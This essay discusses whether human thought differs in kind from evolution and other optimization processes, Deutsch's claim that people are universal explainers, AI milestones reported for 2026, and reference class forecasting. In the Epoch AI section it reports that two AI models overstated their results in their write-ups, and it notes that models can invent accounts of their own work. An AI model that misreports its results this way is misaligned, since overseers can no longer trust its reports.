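The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. In a passage that *Without Miracles* quotes, he called this process fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". The philosopher Karl Popper described science in much the same way, as a series of conjectures that scientists try to refute. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, equates a theory being falsifiable with it being able to undergo selection.

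The idea is older than the theory of natural selection. Alexander Bain published a version of it in 1855, and according to Simonton, Darwin bought the book while writing *On the Origin of Species* but never read it.

People rarely guess at random, but *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that their expectations come from earlier trials whose results they remember. Even the player with 101 tests is guessing in a sense, since she can't tell whether a flip will help until she sees the score.

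Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree. He measures it by v, which is how much a person knows in advance about whether an idea will work, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mathematician who applies the quadratic formula knows it will work, so v is 1. When James Watson was fitting together models of the DNA bases, he knew that one of four combinations had to be right, so v was about 0.25 for each. Simonton then defines the creativity of an idea as

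c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind immediately and u is how useful it proves. A highly creative idea must therefore have a low v, which makes it blind. But this follows from the definition, and Simonton acknowledges that it can look like a tautology. It isn't evidence that people and natural selection find things in the same way.

The theory also gives little weight to the ideas that never come up. No modern chemist would explain a reaction with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Simonton considers such guidance trivial because it doesn't produce anything creative. But it speeds up the search, because a person who never considers most of the useless options has far fewer to test. Mutation has no such filter. A bear in a cold climate is no more likely than a bear in a warm one to be born with a mutation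 for thicker fur.

A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* made a broader argument for continuity. The reader said genetic engineering is a type of evolution, because textbooks define evolution as variation and selection in populations and don't require the variation to be random. The reader may be right about the word, but a definition broad enough to cover both processes omits what makes one of them faster.

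In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett treated thinking as both continuous with natural selection and different from it. He ranked creatures by how their behavior is tested. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behavior, and those with bad designs die. Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat whatever brought a reward. Popperian creatures try actions out in their heads first, so a bad idea can fail without killing them. Gregorian creatures also think with tools they get from their culture, such as words.

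Creatures on every rung depend on trial and error, but a Popperian creature is different in kind because it has an inner model of the world, which the creatures below it lack altogether. This doesn't set humans apart, because Dennett thought many other animals were Popperian too. The physicist David Deutsch accepts Popper's account of knowledge but still thinks the ability to create explanations puts people in a class of their own.

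### Principles that thought shares with evolution

Cognitive load theory, a branch of educational psychology, offers a more detailed list of similarities. Kalyuga (2025), in *Human Cognitive Architecture as an Intelligent Natural Information Processing System*, sets out five principles that apply to both thought and natural selection:

| Principle | Natural selection | Human thought |
|---|---|---|
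| Information store | The genome | Long-term memory |
| Borrowing and reorganizing | Sexual reproduction | Imitating, listening and reading |
| Randomness as genesis | Random mutation | Trial and error, or a search for solutions |
| Narrow limits of change | Few mutations at a time | Limited working memory |
| Environmental organizing and linking | Switching on genes that suit the environment | Using stored knowledge in familiar situations |

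Kalyuga attributes a sixth principle, the explicit intention to learn, only to humans. It is the capacity to suppress an automatic response and deliberately work through something new. For example, children learn to speak by living among people who talk, but they have to make an effort to learn algebra.

The five shared principles are weaker evidence of continuity than they seem. Theorists derived them from an analogy between thought and evolution, so we should expect them to fit both. The labels are also very broad. "Randomness as genesis" covers both mutation, which is not directed at a goal, and human means-ends analysis, in which someone compares the current situation with the goal and looks for a step that reduces the difference.

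The sixth principle is closer to the difference Yudkowsky describes, but it may not be unique to humans. Kalyuga cites comparisons in which great apes were about as good as five-year-old children at suppressing habitual responses. Children keep improving after that age, but that seems more like a difference in degree.

### Markets, science and culture

Markets also produce designs by combining foresight with selection. Companies think about what to make, but customers decide which products survive. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that prices convey information. A manufacturer who sees that tin has become expensive has reason to use less of it, even without knowing why the price rose.

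Improvements spread much faster through a market than through a gene pool. If a company earns 20 percent on its investments, other people will lend it money and copy what it does. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* imagines Henry Ford without these advantages. He has to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more cars and continue like this for about 1,400 rounds to reach a million cars.

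In science, individual researchers reason about what to try, the community keeps what survives criticism, and the results accumulate. A cat learns throughout its life but, as Yudkowsky notes, what it has learned is lost when it dies. People pass on their skills through language and writing.

Much of what makes a person capable comes from other people, as Henrich emphasizes, and this complicates the comparison between a mind and natural selection. In a comment on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky noted that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, which is partly why he speaks of optimization processes and not just optimizers.

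It is therefore fairer to compare natural selection with human civilization than with a single brain, but civilization is still much faster. Farming, writing and industry all appeared within the past 12,000 years, or about 480 human generations. A single gene with a 3 percent advantage needs more generations than that to spread through a population of 100,000.

### What a large gain in speed means for a forecaster

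A process can be much faster than natural selection without differing from it in kind. Genetic algorithms are computer programs that mutate and recombine candidate solutions and keep the best ones. They use the same basic mechanism as natural selection, and Simonton calls them strikingly successful. A computer can run thousands of generations in a second on a simple problem, so a prediction of the program's progress based on the pace of animal evolution would be too low by a factor of billions.

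For predicting when something will happen, then, the number of tests a process needs and the time each one takes matter more than whether thinking differs from selection in kind. In the 100-bit puzzle, a thousand tests at one per human generation would take 25,000 years, while a hundred and one tests at one per minute would take less than two hours. Smarter searching accounts for only a factor of ten in this difference, and faster tests account for the remaining factor of about 13 million.

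In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky similarly says that the speed of a search depends on how good the nearby options are, on resources such as population size, and on how much searching those resources allow. A new optimization process can change how much searching the same resources allow, so he is reluctant to extend old trends past its arrival.

Hanson objected that the historical record doesn't fit this account. Growth seems to have sped up about as much with farming and industry as with the arrival of humans, although only the arrival of humans introduced a new optimization process. Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of how well a process searches. If wolves evolve to hunt 20 percent better but burn 10 percent more energy, the same supply of prey may support fewer wolves. This answer is reasonable, but it makes his own account harder to check. Hanson told him that if he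 couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he had better have other data to support them.

Natural selection and thought share some limits. Neither can beat blind search when a problem has no structure, and a mind without a good model has to test its ideas in the world, as selection does. A faster mind should therefore speed up work it can do in its head much more than work that involves waiting for results. A chemist may think of a promising drug in an afternoon, but testing it in a trial could still take five years.

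## Is there a general power of understanding that only humans have?

David Deutsch, who shares Popper's view of how knowledge grows, thinks that only people can guess at explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they could in principle understand anything that can be understood. He thinks a threshold separates people from every other known system, including chimpanzees and chess programs, and that a chess program doesn't move closer to it by getting better at chess.

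### From universal machines to universal explainers

A pocket calculator can do only the sums that its designers built into it. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that a single machine could do the work of all the others. In a sentence that *From So Simple a Beginning* quotes, he wrote that it could "compute any computable sequence". The machine reads a description of another machine and imitates it step by step. If M is any machine and x is its input, the universal machine U gives the same result:

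U(description of M, x) = M(x)

This is why one phone can serve as a calculator, a map and a chess opponent. With enough time and memory, it could run any program.

Deutsch extended this idea to physics in the 1980s. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he argues that a general-purpose computer could imitate anything a physical object does, to any level of detail. A brain is a physical object, so a computer could in principle think. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) says a simpler argument would have been enough, since brains already show that physical objects can think.

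Deutsch's case for universal explainers goes roughly like this:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another mind runs, given enough time and memory.
2. Technology can supply the extra speed and memory.
3. People already have a program that creates explanations, and nothing in it limits what they can explain.
4. So people can understand anything that any mind can understand.

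The first two steps don't set people apart from animals. In *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch says that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. He considers the program unique, so his claim depends on the third step, but he says nobody knows how the program works.

Deutsch's main argument for the third step is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In the reply, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he writes that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can provide them. He argues that anything still beyond people with that help would have no explanation, and that believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural.

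This reply leaves out the possibility that something could be beyond people but still make sense to another kind of mind. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees in this way, and there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch would say that people have crossed a threshold and chimpanzees haven't, but that is what he needs to show.

Deutsch's reason for expecting a threshold is that other systems became universal in a single jump. Charles Babbage's first calculating machine could only produce mathematical tables, but his next design, which he never finished, could have run any program. Deutsch suspects that the ability to explain arrived the same way, although he presents this in the book as a guess and a tentative assumption.

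He also points out that the recipe for human thought must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and infers that programmers might be missing only a single idea. But a few genetic changes could also have produced more of what apes already had. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts, which fit a scaled-up primate brain, are compatible with either possibility.

Even if humans are unique in the way Deutsch describes, the past can still help predict new minds. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can think as people do, would itself be a person. He compares the fear of rogue AGIs to the old fear that rebellious young people will reject their society's values. If he is right, the whole record of how people treat one another is a guide to how AGIs would behave. He doesn't extend this to existing AI,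 which he considers entirely different.

### Finite minds and simple rule-followers

We can infer little about what a mind can do in practice from its universality in principle. A laptop can carry out a billion simple steps in a second. Someone working through the same steps with a pencil, at one per second, would get the same answer, but she would need about 32 years, which is far too slow to replace the laptop.

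Deutsch accepts that speed matters in this way, but he thinks faster hardware won't give AGIs a special advantage, because people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This prediction about engineering doesn't follow from universality. A program can be moved to a faster computer as soon as someone builds one, but nobody knows how to make a brain run faster. Even a temporary lead could matter a great deal if the machine thinks thousands of times faster.

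A participant in the online discussion argued that limits on memory also limit which ideas a mind can hold. This resembles the earlier example of an animal that remembers only three items and so can never recognize the pattern ABAB. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it, for example by writing things down.

Writing helps only if a person can understand something without having all of it in mind at once. A third participant imagined teaching his kindergarten self the logical operations that computer chips use. The child could have performed every one of them but would have had no idea why.

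The child is in a similar position to any simple rule-follower. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. Hobbyists have built a universal computer out of these cells, but hardly anyone would say the grid understands what it computes.

Deutsch doesn't claim that it does. In another interview, Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he says that the mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on gravity, then went home and wrote down the equations that had taken Einstein years to find. According to Deutsch, Hilbert didn't understand what he had written.

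Deutsch's argument therefore depends on two kinds of universality, one for computing and one for explaining. Turing proved that universal computers are possible, but nobody has proved anything similar about explainers. People can't tell by introspection whether they are universal explainers either, because they can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

### Differences in what people learn

If everyone is a universal explainer, everyone should be able to learn quantum computing. Patel objected that in one survey, more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that a problem this common can't be due to faulty brains. He thinks these adults lack knowledge and habits of thought that they could acquire if their circumstances changed.

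Deutsch gave the example of Brett Hall, a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's relatives learned languages they had never wanted to speak, because they had to emigrate.

Patel then brought up identical twins who grew up in different adoptive families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, he said, which is close to the correlation when the same people are tested on different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unknown trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. Patel replied that nobody has identified such a trait, and that it would have to affect parents very reliably.

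Patel's explanation, that genes affect how well people think, is simpler. But it doesn't refute Deutsch, who allows for differences in speed and memory and accepts that genes can influence the mind's starting program. His theory is hard to refute because it predicts so little about actual people. Under it, someone could study quantum computing for forty years, fail every exam and still be considered able to understand it.

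They also disagreed about animals. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without ever having seen another cat do this. He thought the cat was making a guess and testing it. Deutsch attributed the behavior to a sophisticated genetic program, like the one that lets a wolf run through an unfamiliar forest without hitting trees. He said a dog caught in a bush can't free itself by doing something that temporarily makes matters worse. He added that genes could easily give an animal this ability, so a dog that managed it wouldn't have changed his mind.

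### The claim that thought isn't computation

Deutsch and most of his critics agree that a machine could think. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rulebook to answer notes written in Chinese. People outside think he is fluent, but he is only matching symbols.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. His critics say there would then be two minds in one head, and the man would have access to only one of them.

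Searle also likened the idea of the mind as a computer to older comparisons of the mind with steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics and isn't a metaphor. This is a good answer to the charge that the computer is only the latest machine to be compared with the mind. But simulating a process isn't always the same as carrying it out. A computer that simulates a storm makes nobody wet, although one that simulates addition does add. The two sides disagree about which of these cases understanding resembles more.

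The disagreement over understanding hardly affects a forecast of what machines will do, because Searle's room gives perfect answers whether or not it understands them. A machine without understanding could still prove theorems or take someone's job. Prospect's *The AI delusion* asks, in discussing Turing's test, what evidence would be left for denying that a machine thinks if nobody could tell its answers from a person's.

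In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their thinking can't consist of following rules. He suggested that the brain relies on undiscovered physics.

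The standard objection is that a mathematician can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that their own reasoning is consistent. According to Deutsch, most researchers in quantum computation also doubt that exotic physics explains what is special about the brain.

### Mathematical proofs and other results from 2026

A follower of Deutsch says in *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* that language models only remix their training data. The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence against this view. An OpenAI model disproved a roughly 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. The company also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids can produce infinite values.

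The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was even more famous. In August, Anthropic's Claude failed to prove it but made progress on a related problem, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

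In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to apply them. The plan built on a method that had worked for a related problem, but one of its ingredients has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. The ideas from the simpler setting led him and Claude to consider a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would mimic the missing ingredient. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

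Mathematicians build proofs from existing ideas, so if this counts as remixing because theta lifts already existed, most of their work does too.

Deutsch's distinction between getting an answer and explaining it is more useful here. He imagines dominoes arranged to test whether a number is prime. Someone could follow every domino and correctly predict that a certain one will never fall, without realizing that this is because the number is prime. Alpöge's proof of 17 million lines might be similar. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that a valid proof may give no insight into why the result is true. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he published the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

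But Claude's suggestion doesn't look like following dominoes, because in Alpöge's account, Claude chose the length based on what each link does, which is to mimic the missing ingredient. Researchers could test how far this understanding goes by asking the model to write a short version of the proof, or to say which related conjectures the method can't settle.

The proof is less relevant to Penrose's argument. Lean's checker follows fixed rules, so a blind search would have found the proof eventually, and Gödel's theorem never ruled out a machine finding it. But if a machine can contribute ideas to such a proof, there is less reason to think that mathematical insight requires new physics.

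Other abilities have lagged behind. After one batch of OpenAI's results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's model Astra was not yet building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, the foundation had verified a score of 70.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The same model scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

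By November, it was clear that the games didn't require a power that only people had, though in March they might have seemed to. Scores rose steeply, but that doesn't show that any model crossed a threshold. A game can require several skills at once, so steady improvement in each can produce a sudden improvement in the score.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to what Deutsch means by creativity. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

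This is evidence of a gap between those models and the best human researchers, but it concerns a single method, and newer models have come out since. It also can't show that the models lack a power that all people have, because most people would make no progress on the task, and Deutsch doesn't think such failures disqualify them from being universal explainers.

### What would count against a threshold?

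Deutsch has long denied that anyone can test for general intelligence by observing behavior. According to One Percent Rule's *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, his reason is that an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge in an answer came from the program and how much was already in its input. This objection is serious for a chat about Shakespeare but less serious for an unsolved problem, because nobody could have put the solution into the training data. Epoch AI dealt with the objection by choosing a method that the models had not seen.

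In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a harder case, in which a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes the event where they spoke. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed such a model would convince him it was a general intelligence. He said that we know from people's stories that they are general intelligences, and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

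The Riemann proof doesn't pass this test, because a person chose the problem. Alpöge said after graduating from Harvard that he dreamed of solving it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. But a student who solves a problem her supervisor gave her has still done some thinking. Choosing a problem and solving it are different abilities, and a machine could have one without the other.

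A story is also output, and a model can make one up. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test are a small example. Investigators would have to compare the model's story with records of its work, as a historian compares a scientist's memoir with the lab notebooks.

No such evidence can test Deutsch's broadest claim, that every interesting problem is soluble. He told Patel that it is a philosophical theory and that no experiment could prove it wrong. He defends it by asking for a good explanation of why a particular problem should be insoluble, and he says he hasn't heard one.

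The threshold itself is almost as hard to test, because on Deutsch's account behavior doesn't reliably show whether the ability is present. In his 2019 essay, he argues that early humans could already think creatively, but that their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. An observer would have seen no sign of their creativity. Deutsch also thinks that a machine can become much better at imitating people without getting any closer to thinking.

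A single jump would still be less likely if, for example, a machine kept producing good new explanations in mathematics but couldn't produce any in biology, even with more memory, more time and good teaching. Deutsch assumes that such a partial explainer can't exist. The uneven results of 2026 look somewhat like this, but that may be because the models have had more practice at mathematics, where a computer can check their answers.

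Deutsch has also made two claims about AI that are easier to test. He told Patel that an AGI could come up with the idea for the smartphone at a time when most people thought it wouldn't work, but that "no AI could." He wrote in 2019 that anyone who wants to build an AGI will have to stop defining testable objectives and training programs to meet them. Companies train today's leading models largely this way, first to predict text and then to succeed at tasks.

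If one of these models had an original idea as good as the smartphone, Deutsch would have been wrong either about what AI can do or, if he called the model an AGI, about how to build one. Claude's suggestion about theta lifts is already some evidence against his position, although it is an imperfect test because Alpöge guided Claude. A similar idea from a model that had also chosen the problem would be much harder for him to explain.

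## When does prediction from similar past cases work?

Nobody has settled whether human thought differs in kind from everything else in nature, but forecasters can still ask when past cases are a good guide. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary projects such as writing textbooks and building railways.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he then asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

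Kahneman next asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was about as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

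Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke, and he doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. He favors the outside view because the team had extrapolated from chapters that were easier than the rest, and couldn't foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay it. Other teams had run into similar problems, so Fox's figures already included such delays.

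A base rate is only a starting point. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should begin with the average for the city's women, then guess higher if they learn that her son is the center of his school basketball team.

### Evidence from construction projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this idea into a formal method called reference class forecasting. Subway planners, for example, collect data on comparable projects, work out how far costs exceeded forecasts, and adjust their own forecast to match. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the method moves the best guess toward the average of the class and widens the range around it.

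According to figures cited in *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), planners of a typical rail project have to add 40 percent to their cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68 percent to cut the risk of an overrun to 10 percent.

Britain made the method mandatory for large government projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 British transport projects approved after that date with an earlier government study of 50 large public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. The government had aimed for half of its projects to finish within budget, and 62 percent did. Planners in the United States used computer simulations of risk instead. They aimed for 70 percent of projects to finish within budget, and 53 percent did.

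These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the method works. Park counted only completed projects, which leaves out any that governments abandoned after costs soared. A larger budget is also harder to exceed, even if planners understand the project no better. And the method corrected the average error without identifying which projects would go wrong. Individual results still varied widely, and one British project cost 58 percent less than its estimate while another cost 176 percent more.

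Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting and found the evidence mostly favorable but mixed. In Iceland, the road authority's existing forecasts worked well enough. A long study of a large Danish project found no improvement. An analysis of 57 dams financed by the World Bank concluded that the method would have blocked some bad dams but also some good ones. In another study, the method outperformed others only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

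*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) argues that prediction from similar past cases helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them. A city building its first subway has no experience to correct its optimism, so it has the most to learn from other cities. This argument doesn't extend to things that are new to the world, such as a fusion power plant. Some researchers propose estimating the cost of a fusion plant from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. That may be reasonable, because complex projects tend to overrun for similar reasons, but the same comparison can't be used to predict how much power the plant will produce.

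### One case, many base rates

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten Englishmen but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor treating an English patient with tuberculosis would then have two correct base rates that support opposite advice. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another.

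The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If anyone had kept records of Englishmen with tuberculosis, they would settle the doctor's question. Without such records, the advice doesn't help the doctor choose between the two classes, because neither contains the other.

Narrowing a class also reduces the data available. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate, but left fewer projects to compare and so made the results less reliable. *Multitudinous outside views* gives an extreme example, predicting how long North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother died at about 46. It might be better to look at dictators, or more narrowly at dictators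 of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program and was later killed, a class whose only member is Kim.

In 2007, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every major account of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. He concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On this view, Kim has one chance of dying next year given that he is a North Korean man of a certain age and another given that he is a dictator, but no single chance independent of such conditions. This explains why the numbers differ, but anyone making a prediction still has to pick one.

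People can also pick the class that gives the answer they want. Suppose a skeptic puts superhuman AI in the same class as prophecies of a new world, which have a dismal record. A believer replies that AI belongs with flying machines and trips to the Moon, which many people also dismissed. The skeptic then proposes another class, and so on, in an exchange known as reference class tennis. To end it, they would have to discuss why the prophecies failed and the flying machines worked, and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

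### What makes an analogy good

Philosophers of science have tried to say which resemblances support a prediction. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his reasoning in two columns, a format devised by the philosopher Mary Hesse:

| Earth | Mars |
|---|---|
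| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Supports life | May support life |

Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the connections among the features of each one. She thought a good analogy needs both, and that the shared features must be causally tied to the feature being predicted. Reid's list of similarities is fairly long, but he gave little reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis leads to life.

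Adding more similarities doesn't improve a prediction if they are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same color as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do.

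Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as color, a crooked path and the ability to melt metal. Pointed metal objects attracted the laboratory kind, so he predicted they would attract lightning. He was right, although he didn't know what connected these properties. *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind* (Nappo, 2021) gives examples from physics, biology and economics of scientific analogies that don't depend on causes.

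Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposed a looser standard. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the predicted one, but the connection can be statistical or mathematical. The new case must also have no known difference that would break the connection. John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each good analogy depends on facts about its own subject.

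Forecasters still have good reason to look for causes. Franklin could test his idea, and he ended his argument by writing "Let the experiment be made." He only needed the analogy to justify the test. Someone predicting what superhuman AI will do before it exists can't run a test, so the analogy has to support the prediction by itself. Kahneman's textbook team had an analogy that could do this, because long projects with many contributors are exposed to illness, lost enthusiasm and trouble with officials, which cause delay.

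### Textbooks, Moon rockets and the afterlife

In *The Outside View’s Domain*, Yudkowsky makes the case for causes through a skeptic named Phaecrinon, who objects when Plato infers life after death from the cycle of sleeping and waking. Plato replies that research has shown the outside view to be more accurate, so pointing out differences between death and sleep is just an excuse. Phaecrinon answers that the research concerned tasks that people repeat, and he describes three situations that call for different methods:

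| Situation | Sign | Best guide |
|---|---|---|
| Many people attempt a similar task, and nobody can calculate the details | Forecasts are imprecise and usually too optimistic | The record of past attempts |
| Engineers build something new from parts they understand precisely | They routinely predict the results accurately | A detailed model |
| A process is poorly understood and perhaps unlike any other | People disagree about what it resembles | Possibly nothing, or cautious reasoning about causes |

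Different questions about AI can fall into different rows. The cost of a new data center belongs in the first row, since companies have built many of them. The speed of a new chip belongs mostly in the second. The behavior of a mind far more capable than any human seems to belong in the third. A reader of the dialogue similarly suggested that the outside view works better for predicting how much one small team will contribute to AI than for predicting how powerful AI can become.

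When a process is poorly understood, Phaecrinon would draw even a tentative conclusion only if the considerations overwhelmingly favored one side. But he thinks people who argue about causes can at least find out where they disagree, and may eventually be able to test those points. If they argue by analogy instead, and one compares life to sleep while the other compares it to a candle, they have no obvious way to continue.

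One of the good replies Yudkowsky gives Plato is that a poor estimate may still be the best available. Someone who has only ever watched people sleep should guess that a cat sleeps about eight hours a day. Cats sleep much longer, but the observer had nothing better to go on. This is a fair point, provided that the observer also gives a wide range. Phaecrinon objects to people who are as confident about the cat as they would be about another person.

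Plato also warns that people too easily claim that their case is special. He imagines the first person to write a textbook, who has always finished Christmas shopping one day early. This person reasons that traffic and crowds can delay shopping but a book is entirely under the writer's control, so it should be done even earlier. Textbooks usually take far longer than planned, even though the argument sounds sensible. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues call this habit of claiming to be a special case uniqueness bias, and find it among the planners of large projects. One safeguard is to ask whether the planner would have mentioned the difference from past cases if it had made the forecast worse.

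Plato says that even in engineering, we have reason to trust detailed models only because engineers have so often been right. That seems correct, but the record doesn't have to come from similar machines. The designers of the first Moon rocket didn't need a history of similar rockets because they could rely on the track record of the calculations they used. People who predict how superhuman minds will behave by reasoning from causes have no comparable record.

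Yudkowsky ends his dialogue with an objection from Plato that Phaecrinon doesn't answer. Plato says that two people who reason about causes may agree more easily, but they could be agreeing on something foolish, and either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view. This can't be settled in general, because it depends on how much is known about the causes.

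### Using several classes at once

A forecaster can combine a base rate with a causal model, and can use more than one reference class. One study in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues started with a forecast from a reference class, then adjusted it using a model of the particular project. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either method alone, although the study used simulated decisions rather than real projects.

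*Multitudinous outside views* recommends consulting several reference classes, but its readers pointed out that someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one. The possible classes are unlimited, and people consider only the few that come to mind. Combining classes also helps less when they share a flaw. Ten analogies between AI and earlier machines would all mislead in the same direction if AI differs from those machines in an important way.

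*Multitudinous outside views* argues that a causal model is more useful than a clever system of weights, citing Tesla's share price as an example. The shares cost $1,800 at the time, but for 90 percent of the previous year they had cost between $200 and $1,000. Using those prices as a base rate would have suggested that the shares were about to collapse. But if share prices move more or less randomly from their current level, the useful history is how much they tend to move, and the choice of companies to compare matters much less.

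### Should forecasters drop the term "outside view"?

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should stop using the phrase "outside view". He estimated that only about 20 percent of the uses he came across involved reference classes. When he listed the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views, one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that people make hunches seem better supported than they are by calling them an "outside view". Suppose someone thinks that AI researchers are biased toward exciting predictions, and so moves a forecast ten years later. The adjustment may be wise, but studies of railway budgets don't support it, because the person chose the ten years by intuition. Kokotajlo would prefer people to name the method they are actually using, even if it is a guess.

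Yudkowsky feared that people would keep arguing by analogy and start calling it reference class forecasting. He proposed that a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. By this test, Kahneman's textbook team belonged with the teams that Fox remembered. The first superhuman AI would probably differ from any set of earlier inventions more than they differ from each other, since none of them could think for itself.

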